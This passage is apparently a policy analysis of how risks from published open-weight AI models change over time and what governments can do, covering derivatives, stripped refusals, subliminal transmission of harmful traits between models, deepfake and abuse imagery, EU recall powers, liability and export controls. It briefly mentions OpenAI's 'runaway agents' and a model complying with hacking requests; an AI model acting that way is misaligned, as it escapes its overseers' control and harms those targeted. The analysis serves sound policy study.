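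Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees also recommend a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials, which would list the models inside a product. The list wouldn't detect a backdoor, but once somebody had found one, companies could look up which of their products contained the affected model. At present, as Tse and colleagues point out, a flaw in a popular base model can spread to many applications at once, and a developer who doesn't know that their product contains the model won't know there is anything to fix.

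## How do the risks of a released model change over the years?

The weights in a downloaded file stay the same, but the risk they pose changes over time. It rises as people find new ways to use the model and as the computers that run it get cheaper, and it falls as better models replace it and its likely victims learn to protect themselves.

### Getting more out of the same weights

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a finished model. These include giving the model a search engine, having it produce many answers and picking the best, and writing a program around it that splits a long job into steps.

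The researchers compared these methods by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing power the developer would have had to use in training to get the same improvement. For example, the gain is 5 if a model with a search engine does as well as a model without one that was trained with five times as much computing power. Most of the methods they surveyed had a gain of more than 5 on at least one relevant test, and some had a gain of more than 20. Fine-tuning, for the methods that needed it, typically took less than 1% of the computing power used in the original training.

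Each of these gains was measured on tests that suited the method, so they can't simply be multiplied together. Developers also now use many of these methods before release. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, which may leave less for outsiders to add.

Outsiders still find ways to add capabilities to released models, though. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta published in July 2024, was poor at competition mathematics. Six months later DeepSeek fine-tuned it on reasoning written by R1, and the resulting model solved about half the problems in a difficult competition. Meta could not have tested for this before release, because R1 didn't exist yet. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous was also limited to the methods of August 2025, so its reassuring result will become less reliable as methods improve.

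People also build tools for misuse around existing models. In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee cite public reports that the attacker used a free Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's models are also available through hosting services, so the attacker may not have downloaded the weights.

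### Cheaper to run

The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the performance of AI chips per dollar improves by about 30% a year. At that rate, the $200,000 of processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $54,000 after five years:

$200,000 ÷ 1.3⁵ ≈ $54,000

That is still too much for most hobbyists, and prices can rise for a while when AI companies are buying as many chips as they can.

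Volunteers compress models to make them cheaper to run. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen cuts the file size by three-quarters, usually with some loss of quality. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025. Compressed models made up about 1% of downloads in 2023 and 12% in 2025. Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. A user with little technical skill can therefore benefit from work that someone else has already done.

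Renting is getting cheaper too. The average price of a token on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model a customer chooses, fell by 83% between early January and mid-November 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. But the cost of running any particular model probably fell by less, because the average also covers hosted models and falls whenever customers move to cheaper models.

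### A model's descendants

A popular model can have hundreds or thousands of derivatives. In a 2024 study, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues traced 52,227 language models on Hugging Face to 299 base models, an average of about 175 per base model.

People keep making new derivatives of a model long after its release. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that 11% of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Meta's Llama models, even though Meta had published very little in the previous year. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 69%.

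Most derivatives are probably harmless, and many are useful. The roughly 8,000 listings that CBS News found for models with their refusals edited out are about 0.3% of the nearly three million public models on Hugging Face. But any fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident, and the original developer's warnings may not reach people who use a derivative of a derivative. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models and found that derivatives tend to have more permissive licences than the models they were made from, even when those models had restrictive licences. The derivatives' descriptions are also shorter and contain more automatically generated text.

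### Downloads are not users

The leading open language models had reached about 2.04 billion total downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, including those from automated tests, but a company that downloads a model once and runs it on a thousand machines can count as a single download.

Automatic downloads distort the figures for old models most. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a popular program for running models, which downloaded a small Meta model from 2022 whenever its developers tested their code. To limit this problem, the researchers counted no more than one download per user per day and excluded models more than a year old from many results. Excluding older models makes sense in a study of market share, but it would also hide the people who still use them.

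Records of requests are closer to actual use. The House committees reported that 60% of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). The committees warn that such data could "drastically understate" how common these models are, because nobody bills a company for running a model on its own machines.

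OpenRouter could also overstate their share because its customers are mostly developers who can compare prices, and American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. On Vercel, a cloud platform for web developers, open models handled nearly a third of requests in June 2026, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Among the general public, hosted American products still dominate. UA.News cites an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in which American models accounted for more than 90% of traffic to US and Chinese AI websites in August 2025.

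*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at scientific papers that used a single family of models and found that 44.0% of those from 2026 used an open-weight one. Qwen appeared in 22.0% of the papers and gpt-oss in only 0.7%, although gpt-oss-120b alone had more than three million downloads a month.

We cannot infer from any of these measures how many people misuse a model. If downloads rise tenfold, the number of misusers could also rise tenfold, or it could stay the same if the new downloads come from automated tests.

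### Does anyone install the update?

When a developer fixes a flaw in an open-weight model, it often publishes the repaired version under a new name. Programs usually load a model by name, so they keep loading the old one until somebody edits the code. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025), a study of open-source projects that rely on existing models, shows how a program can load a multilingual version of BERT, a Google model from 2018, with one line of code.

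A developer can instead replace the file under the old name. Programs that check for changes will then download the new file, which may alter how a product works without its maker noticing. Ajibode and colleagues found that about 41% of changes to weight files on Hugging Face did not appear in the model's name or documentation. A user who has heard about a repair may therefore struggle to tell whether they already have it.

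A company can quickly change the model name in its code, but it also has to test the new model and redo any fine-tuning. Anysphere, for instance, would have to repeat its own training to move Composer 2 to a newer Moonshot model. The House committees say replacing such derivatives can take months. They compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove.

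Users switch when the new model is clearly better or cheaper. In January 2025, Meta's models handled 37.4% of the open-model tokens that Lambert and Brand counted on OpenRouter. A year later, no Meta model was among the ten most used.

Some users keep using an old version of a model even when switching is easy. In one week of late 2026, OpenRouter's customers used about 100 trillion tokens with an updated version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 13.5 trillion with the previous version, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. The old version handled about 12% of the combined total. People who run their own copies are probably slower to switch, because they have to download and set up the new model.

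These figures come from ordinary product updates. Users have less reason to switch to a version with a safety fix if the fix makes no visible difference to their work, and anyone who wants to use the flaw has a reason to avoid the fix.

### When a model's answers become training data

People post models' answers on the web, and developers train later models on text from the web. DeepSeek has acknowledged that some of the web pages it used to train the base model for R1 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that its model may have learnt from them indirectly. A model can therefore learn from another model's answers without anybody deliberately distilling it. Withdrawing a model wouldn't remove the text it has already produced.

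In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on the output of the one before. Later generations lost rare facts and eventually produced nonsense. In the same year, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the problem largely disappears if developers keep the original human text and add the generated text to it. Developers normally keep their old data, so a careful company's models are unlikely to collapse in this way.

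A released model might also pass on unwanted behaviour to models trained on its output. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model favour owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a second model on those lists. The second model also began to favour owls. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with obvious bad associations. The effect generally appeared only when both models started from the same base model. This is common among open-weight models, many of which descend from Qwen, but nobody has shown that ordinary web text spreads a released model's faults in this way.

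### When stronger models come along

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months, partly because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. Much better models now run on phones, so deleting every remaining copy of GPT-2 would do almost nothing to reduce fake news. GPT-2's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people could do without it, has fallen close to zero, but the total risk from fake text is not close to zero because other models can produce it.

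How quickly this happens depends partly on how far open-weight models are behind hosted ones. Epoch AI estimated the gap at between 5 and 22 months in 2024, depending on the test, and at about three months on average in October 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gave a more cautious estimate of less than a year.

In September 2026 Mozilla estimated the gap at three to six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Epoch AI later put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggests the gap could grow to nine months, because Chinese companies are finding it harder to rent advanced chips and distill American models. Qian says in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones.

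The gap in one dangerous skill can be smaller than the average gap. The House committees, citing GLM-5.3's results, say it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity.

An attacker may still have reason to use an open model when a stronger hosted one exists, because the host may refuse their requests or report them. That reason disappears once they can run a stronger open-weight model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August, so anyone with the hardware to run both soon had little reason to choose GLM-5.2 for hacking.

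Small models can stay attractive for longer, because a user with a laptop cannot run a better model that needs a data centre. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked.

An old model can also stay in use because people have built add-ons and tutorials for it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was almost two years old when Runway deleted it. According to Longpre and colleagues, two re-uploaded copies then accounted for 3.5% of all downloads of models that had appeared on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025. The more popular copy ranked second, behind DeepSeek-R1. Better image models existed by then, but thousands of add-ons and tutorials worked only with the old one.

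### When society adapts

Risk can also fall because the world becomes harder to attack, for example when software makers fix the flaws that a model can find. Attackers can still use the model to look for new flaws, but defenders can look for them too, using newer models.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to adapt. Society can make a harmful use less likely, stop an attempt from causing harm, or limit the damage afterwards. With scams that imitate a relative's voice, for example, police can pursue the scammers, banks can delay unusual payments and victims can get their money back.

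Tse and colleagues argue that the same model can be too dangerous to release in one year and acceptable in another, depending on how well society can absorb the harm. One safeguard they cite is requiring companies that make DNA to check each order for dangerous sequences, which would protect against every biology model, including those already released.

But adaptation takes time and money, and some organizations will adapt late. A browser can update itself overnight, while a hospital may use the same scanner software for fifteen years. An old model could therefore remain a danger to old equipment long after it has become useless against modern systems.

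### Ten small risks

Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each release looks acceptable by itself. Suppose developers publish ten models at the same time. Each creates a 0.5% chance per year of a serious event that would not otherwise have happened, and the chances are independent. Ten models over five years gives 50 chances for something to go wrong. The probability of at least one serious event is

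1 − 0.995^50 ≈ 22%.

Now suppose the ten models all have the same dangerous ability. An attacker who has one of them gains nothing from the other nine, so together they are only as dangerous as one:

1 − 0.995^5 ≈ 2.5%.

The total also depends on when the models come out and how their risks change. The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one serious event in five years |
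|---|---|
| Ten independent risks that grow by half each year | 49% |
| Ten independent risks that stay the same | 22% |
| The same, but with two models released at the start of each year | 14% |
| Ten independent risks that halve each year | 9% |
| One full risk, and nine models that each add a tenth as much | 4.6% |
| Ten exact duplicates | 2.5% |

The 0.5% is invented, and nobody has a reliable figure to replace it. The calculation is still useful because it shows how much the result depends on overlap and on whether the risk from each model grows or shrinks.

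Open models overlap more in some abilities than in others. Many can already write a convincing scam email, so releasing one more that can do so adds little risk. But GLM-5.3 completed some of Anthropic's hacking tasks when two rival open models completed none, so its hacking ability did not simply duplicate theirs. That difference may shrink as rivals catch up.

The chances are also unlikely to be fully independent, because the same criminal group might try several models and one improvement in defences might protect against all of them. The 22% comes from treating ten releases as separate dangers, and someone who thinks it's too high should be able to say which of them overlap.

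### Harm that has already added up

Image models cause a different kind of harm, which affects individuals and happens many times a day. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted nearly 35,000 models that anyone could download to make images of a particular person. The models had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022, or about 430 times each on average. Women were the targets of 96% of the models. The targets ranged from international celebrities to people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

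Most of these were small add-ons to Stable Diffusion or to Flux, a newer family of image models. Making one could take as few as 20 pictures of the person and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The developers of the underlying models didn't make the add-ons, but they made them possible by releasing the weights.

Download counts don't measure how many images people made or shared, but the study found that many of the models were openly intended for making sexual images without consent.

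The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and helps remove child sexual abuse material online, reported in January 2026 that its analysts had found 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The true total is certainly higher, because the charity can only count what it finds. Better searching could explain some of the rise, but probably not most of it, given its size. The figures don't show which model produced each video.

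Newer models made GPT-2 irrelevant, but they haven't solved this problem. A better open image model gives abusers another tool, and a better hosted model is no substitute if it refuses their requests. Victims can't adapt much, since nobody can realistically keep every photograph of themselves off the internet. Even if all the models disappeared, people would still have the images already made with them.

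### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers a way to think about these two patterns in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive risk is the risk of a sudden catastrophe, such as one caused by an uncontrollable superintelligent AI. An accumulative risk builds up as smaller harms weaken society's institutions, until a shock that society would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She imagines manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights making one another worse.

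Kasirzadeh is writing about AI in general, but the distinction also applies to released weights. A model that helped someone start a pandemic would be a decisive risk. Fake images, scams and automated propaganda could contribute to an accumulative one. The calculation above covers only single events, so it would leave out accumulative harm even if every number in it were right.

One objection is that societies also repair damage. Suppose AI causes 100 units of harm each year, and each year society repairs 20% of the harm left over from before. The total rises at first but levels off at 500 units, where the yearly repairs equal the new harm. It would keep rising only if new harm grew or repair slowed. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore depends largely on whether these harms damage the institutions that do the repairing, such as courts, elections and a trusted press. They could, but listing many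 harms doesn't prove that they do.

The idea is also hard to test, because almost any bad social trend could count as a step towards collapse, and nobody knows where the point of no return would be. Kasirzadeh could reply that decisive risks are hard to test too, and that waiting for proof of either kind of risk would be a poor plan.

It is also unclear how much open release adds to systemic risks, since hosted models can produce propaganda and disrupt the economy too. Tse and colleagues leave these risks out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes them worse. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and publishes weights, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is reasonable for economic disruption. It is much less convincing for sexual deepfakes, where people rely on open models because hosted ones refuse to make them.

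A harm also doesn't have to threaten civilisation to be worth preventing. The people in the deepfake models have been wronged even if society never collapses. A late response to this kind of harm can still do some good. Taking down a model after somebody has used it to start a pandemic would achieve very little, but a measure against deepfake models that arrives three years late can still protect the people who would have been targeted in the fourth year.

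## What can governments order once the weights are public?

Governments can order companies to stop supplying a model and can stop businesses within their reach from using it, but they can't recover copies from people they can't identify. European law nevertheless includes a power to recall AI models, and in September 2026 the European Commission publicly pointed out that it could use this power.

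### The recall power in the EU AI Act

*Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines withdrawal and recall. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after the provider has supplied it to "deployers".

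Both definitions depend on a measure's aim, so an attempt may count as a recall even if some copies survive. The word "deployers" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a hobbyist with a model on a laptop. The definitions cover AI *systems*, meaning working products such as chatbots, and the Act doesn't separately define the recall of a *model*.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage determines the maximum for companies with a turnover above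 €500 million. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

The EU AI Act partly exempts developers of open models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation the Act otherwise requires. It still has to summarise its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright.

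The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A standard estimate is six calculations per weight for each token of training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is almost four times the threshold, so publishing the weights wouldn't exempt a new model of this kind. Article 93 also has no exception for open models, so the Commission could apparently ask for a recall of a small open model that is exempt from the paperwork.

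The European Commission explains in its guidance that the rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. But a fine would be hard to collect from a company with no office, staff or customers in Europe.

### What could a provider do to comply?

Suppose the Commission asks a company to recall a model it published a year ago. The company can delete its download page, stop hosting the model, ask other sites to remove their copies, warn the business customers it knows about and publish a safer replacement. But it can't make anyone delete their copy, as Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed.

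A company that had taken all these steps could argue that it complied, because its measures *aimed* to take the model out of service. The Commission could reply that the company created the problem by publishing a model it knew it couldn't recall. The wording seems to favour the company, but no court is known to have ruled on this.

The people who make altered versions are even harder to reach. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Editing the refusals out of GLM-5.3 took far less. Someone who strips out a model's safeguards would therefore not normally count as the provider of the altered model, and the Commission couldn't send them an Article 93 request.

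The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models is more realistic. Özcan and colleagues note that it acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages their developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to users.

### Has the Commission recalled anything?

The Commission isn't publicly known to have used Article 93 against anyone. So far it has asked questions.

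The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. More than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data had to provide them and describe how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission asked a separate group, which it didn't name, about safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release.

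On 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's runaway agents, a European Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had learnt of some of them from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said requests for information always come first and that investigations were possible.

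These incidents involved models that OpenAI and Anthropic keep on their own servers and could switch off the same day. The Commission will probably find it easiest to use its recall power against companies like these, which have European customers and control all the copies. A successful recall of a hosted model would be very weak evidence that the power works on published weights.

### Who pays for the damage?

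Someone may have to compensate the people a model harms, even if nobody can recall it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can ease the burden of proof if the technical evidence is too complex.

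The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover lost business or damage to reputation, so a victim of a deepfake would usually have to rely on another law.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software, or a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control. A company that hosts a model has that control for as long as it runs the service. The developer of an open-weight model can offer a repaired version but can't install it on anyone's computer, and according to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer shouldn't be liable when the owner doesn't install an update the manufacturer supplied.

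This is fair to the developer, but it lets a company reduce its later responsibilities by giving up control. The company would still be liable for any defect present when it published the model, even though it could no longer fix every copy.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a volunteer who shares a model for free is exempt. But a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services may well be acting commercially, and courts will have to decide such cases. They may also have to decide whether a file of weights on its own is a product or only a component of one.

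If a company builds a volunteer's free model into something it sells, the company is liable, not the volunteer. That makes sense because the company can test the model, limit what it does and replace it. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others also counts as a manufacturer. A company that fine-tunes a model badly and sells it could therefore owe compensation even if its changes were too small to make it a provider under the AI Act guidelines. An anonymous person who uploads an altered model probably won't compensate anybody.

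### When regulators ordered companies to delete models

US regulators have made several companies destroy AI models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The company had to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with data it had collected from children without proper parental consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete algorithms developed from images of its customers and tell third parties to do the same.

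These orders worked, as far as outsiders can tell, because each company knew where its models were and risked serious penalties if it lied about deleting them. Rite Aid also knew which suppliers to contact. None of the three had published its weights.

The orders also had a different purpose from a safety recall. The FTC wanted to stop companies from profiting from data they shouldn't have collected or kept. It could still pursue that aim after a company had published a model, by barring the company from using or selling it. But if Everalbum had published its models in 2019, an order to Everalbum would not have stopped other people from using their copies to recognise faces.

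### Why export controls stopped Fable 5

The US order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 relied on export controls, which normally govern what companies may send abroad. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied such controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train one.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department can send a company a confidential letter telling it that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country.

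According to the essay, the department probably lacked the authority for its action. The department cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to nearly all foreigners. It's also unclear whether answering a question "releases" a model, since the user never sees the weights. The department could argue that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But the same regulations let American companies give foreign colleagues the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled person could laboriously reconstruct the controlled source code from it. By that logic, the possibility of distillation isn't enough to make every answer an export.

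US export rules mostly don't apply to open-weight models, because they don't cover software and technology that are already public. Handing over the weights themselves would probably count as a release, but inno3, a French open-source consultancy, says a model is in principle outside the rules if anyone can download it in full without the developer deciding who gets it. Requiring a licence to send a file to Germany makes little sense if people in Germany can already download it.

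An earlier US rule, from January 2025, made the same distinction. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations but left out open-weight models, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* notes. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, but National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* says the Commerce Department only announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and never removed it from the regulations, so it could resume enforcement without notice.

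*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still help after developers lose control, but only "at the right chokepoints". Before publication, the developer is an obvious chokepoint because it has the only copies. However, requiring a licence to publish would face a constitutional challenge in the United States. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

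Export controls are also the wrong tool for a foreign model that Americans want to download. The United States has separate powers over technology from foreign adversaries, which it used in 2024 against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. The Commerce Department banned new sales and, from late September that year, updates. Existing customers could legally keep using the software, but antivirus software that can't detect new viruses soon becomes useless. A similar ban would have much less effect on a language model, which needs no updates to keep working.

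### China's draft controls

China may soon restrict the publication of some of its own models. In October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) bases its account largely on reports by news agencies and the *South China Morning Post*.

The draft covers core technologies behind models trained on important Chinese data, and models that meet technical thresholds. The reported thresholds include:

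- training that takes 10²⁶ calculations, or about two and a half times the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B
- two trillion or more weights, which is about five times as many as Llama 3.1 405B has
- a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards

A company can check the first two thresholds before release. It usually can't know a model's ranking until people have used the model, and the weights may be public by then. The ranking would work better as a threshold when a developer offers a hosted version first. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The model topped a major coding leaderboard while the weights were still unpublished. Under a rule like this, officials would have had up to eleven days to step in.

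The Chinese rules were still a draft in October, and the public could comment until 15 November. They would not restrict hosted access through websites, apps and APIs. Weights that developers have already published would reportedly be exempt too, which is the same gap as in the American rules. Officials may see no point in controlling those weights, or they may not want to upset existing users. The commerce ministry also promised open-source technologies immediate clearance when a company files for a licence. Alex Colville, who studies Chinese AI at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it wasn't clear what this would mean in practice.

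If clearance really is automatic, the controls will mainly give Beijing a list of what companies are about to publish. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks the government isn't cutting off the supply of open models but is making clear that it can. As recently as July, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?*

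A Chinese licensing rule could stop the weights of a Chinese model from becoming public, which no American ban can do. The United States would have to persuade China to use the rule for that purpose.

### Is a ban futile?

Critics often say banning a published model would be pointless. Tony Peng, who writes about AI, argues that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers.

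MacCarthy (2026) disagrees in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He wants the government to test open models and ban only those that prove too dangerous. People mostly get weights from sites like Hugging Face and run large models on machines rented from companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and US law applies to all these companies. He compares a ban to gun control, which hasn't failed merely because some criminals still have guns.

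The comparison with guns isn't very good, because a gun can't be copied and sent to thousands of people online. MacCarthy's other examples, pirated material and child sexual abuse images, are closer. Enforcement hasn't eliminated either, but it has pushed much of the abuse material off ordinary websites, and most people would think it absurd to stop enforcement because some copies survive.

A government has several places to apply pressure, and each misses different people.

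| Where the government acts | Whom this reaches | Whom this misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that host weights | Casual users, and companies whose software downloads models automatically | People who already have the file or get it directly from someone else |
| Cloud providers | Many people who need rented hardware to run a large model | Owners of suitable hardware, customers of foreign clouds, and customers whose provider can't tell what they are running |
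| Businesses that use the model | Large companies with lawyers and auditors | Criminals, and companies that don't know the model is inside a product they bought |
| App shops and search engines | People looking for a ready-made app | People who run the model themselves |
| Individuals who possess the model | People whose computers the police already have reason to search | Nearly everyone else, including people abroad |

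The EU has begun to use app shops and search engines this way. On 2 December 2026 it banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. On the same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. Removing these apps could prevent a good deal of harm, though it won't stop someone who already has the model and knows how to use it. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate probably won't learn to run an image model at home if the app disappears.

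In February 2025 the British government announced plans to make it a crime to possess AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material. Police can't search every hard drive, but such a law would let them charge people when they find the tools during another investigation. A ban on possession is easier to justify for a model with no legitimate use than for a general model that millions of people use for programming.

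### It depends on which risk

A ban would be most effective against the risks of ordinary business use. If the government worried that a particular model had a backdoor or wrote insecure code, it could tell companies to stop using it, and most large ones would obey. Copies kept by hobbyists wouldn't matter much. Replacing the model could take a company months, as the House committees pointed out, and someone would first have to find out which products contain it.

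Ordering every large hosting site to remove a model would be moderately effective against misuse by people with little skill or patience. When Civitai banned models of real people, users could move them to Hugging Face, but an order to every large site would have left those users with fewer places to upload them.

A ban would be least effective against a capable group that needs only one copy. The group may be abroad, and may have downloaded the model on the day it came out. Even hosted models are hard to keep from a determined foreign customer. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* describes how OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. This was legal, although the US government lists all three parent companies as having likely links to the Chinese military.

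MacCarthy accepts that foreign facilities and users are the real difficulty, and he proposes cooperating with China. He thinks the United States would have more leverage if it required safety testing for any model sold or supplied in the US market. Its voluntary review programme currently apparently leaves out open-weight models. A Chinese company that gives its weights away and earns little in America might not care about a testing requirement, but the American companies that host its models would.

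The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one supplier controls an ability or only decides who can get it easily. For hacking, recent experience suggests the latter. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, and by August a Chinese company had announced a model that came close to it on one demanding test. A ban on GLM-5.3 would have to be followed by bans on later models. Still, a few months' delay is useful if defenders use the time to fix their software.

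Some people want governments to place duties on everyone who controls part of how a model is made, distributed or used. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the web publishing software Drupal, compares this to road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars that serve drunk customers have separate obligations. Model developers would test their models, hosting sites would check files and record where they came from, product makers would limit what a model can do, and users would answer for deliberate misuse.

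The essay accepts that a government might have to block a release if the model would make mass-casualty or similarly severe harm much easier than existing tools do, and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Its author hadn't seen public evidence of such an open model by July 2026. The second condition is hard to meet once the weights are out, so a government using this test would almost always have to act before publication, when it has the least evidence of what people will do with the model.

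### Competition, liberty and sovereignty

Even a ban that worked could do more harm than good, for example by protecting the largest companies from competition. Open models are often cheaper, and they give customers an alternative if a hosting company raises its prices. If only a few rich laboratories can afford to satisfy the rules, the public could have fewer choices without being any safer. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* accuses Anthropic of seeking restrictions that would remove its main open rivals. Anthropic's chief executive denies supporting a ban on open-weight models and says all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests.

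Testing all models is fairer than banning one kind, but the same test can have unequal results. A hosted model can pass because of its outer filters, while an open model loses such filters when somebody downloads it. If regulators test an open model without its safeguards, as they should, some models will be legal to host but illegal to publish. The developer of an open model may call that discrimination, although the two kinds of release carry different risks.

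The case for restrictions rests on safety as well as commercial interests. CNAS (2026) cites US government tests in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. These results are a good reason to warn businesses and to ask hosts for stronger filters, but they are weaker evidence for a ban, because people can remove the refusals from American open models too.

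The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more worried about what governments would do with the power to restrict models. It thinks open models can prevent a top-down system that lets a government interfere with access to information. The Fable 5 episode makes this concern harder to dismiss. The US government used an unpublished letter to remove a model from public use worldwide, and National Law Review notes that nothing about it appeared in the official journal where US agencies publish their rules. A government with the same power over every website and cloud provider could use that power against models that embarrass it, as well as models that help hackers.

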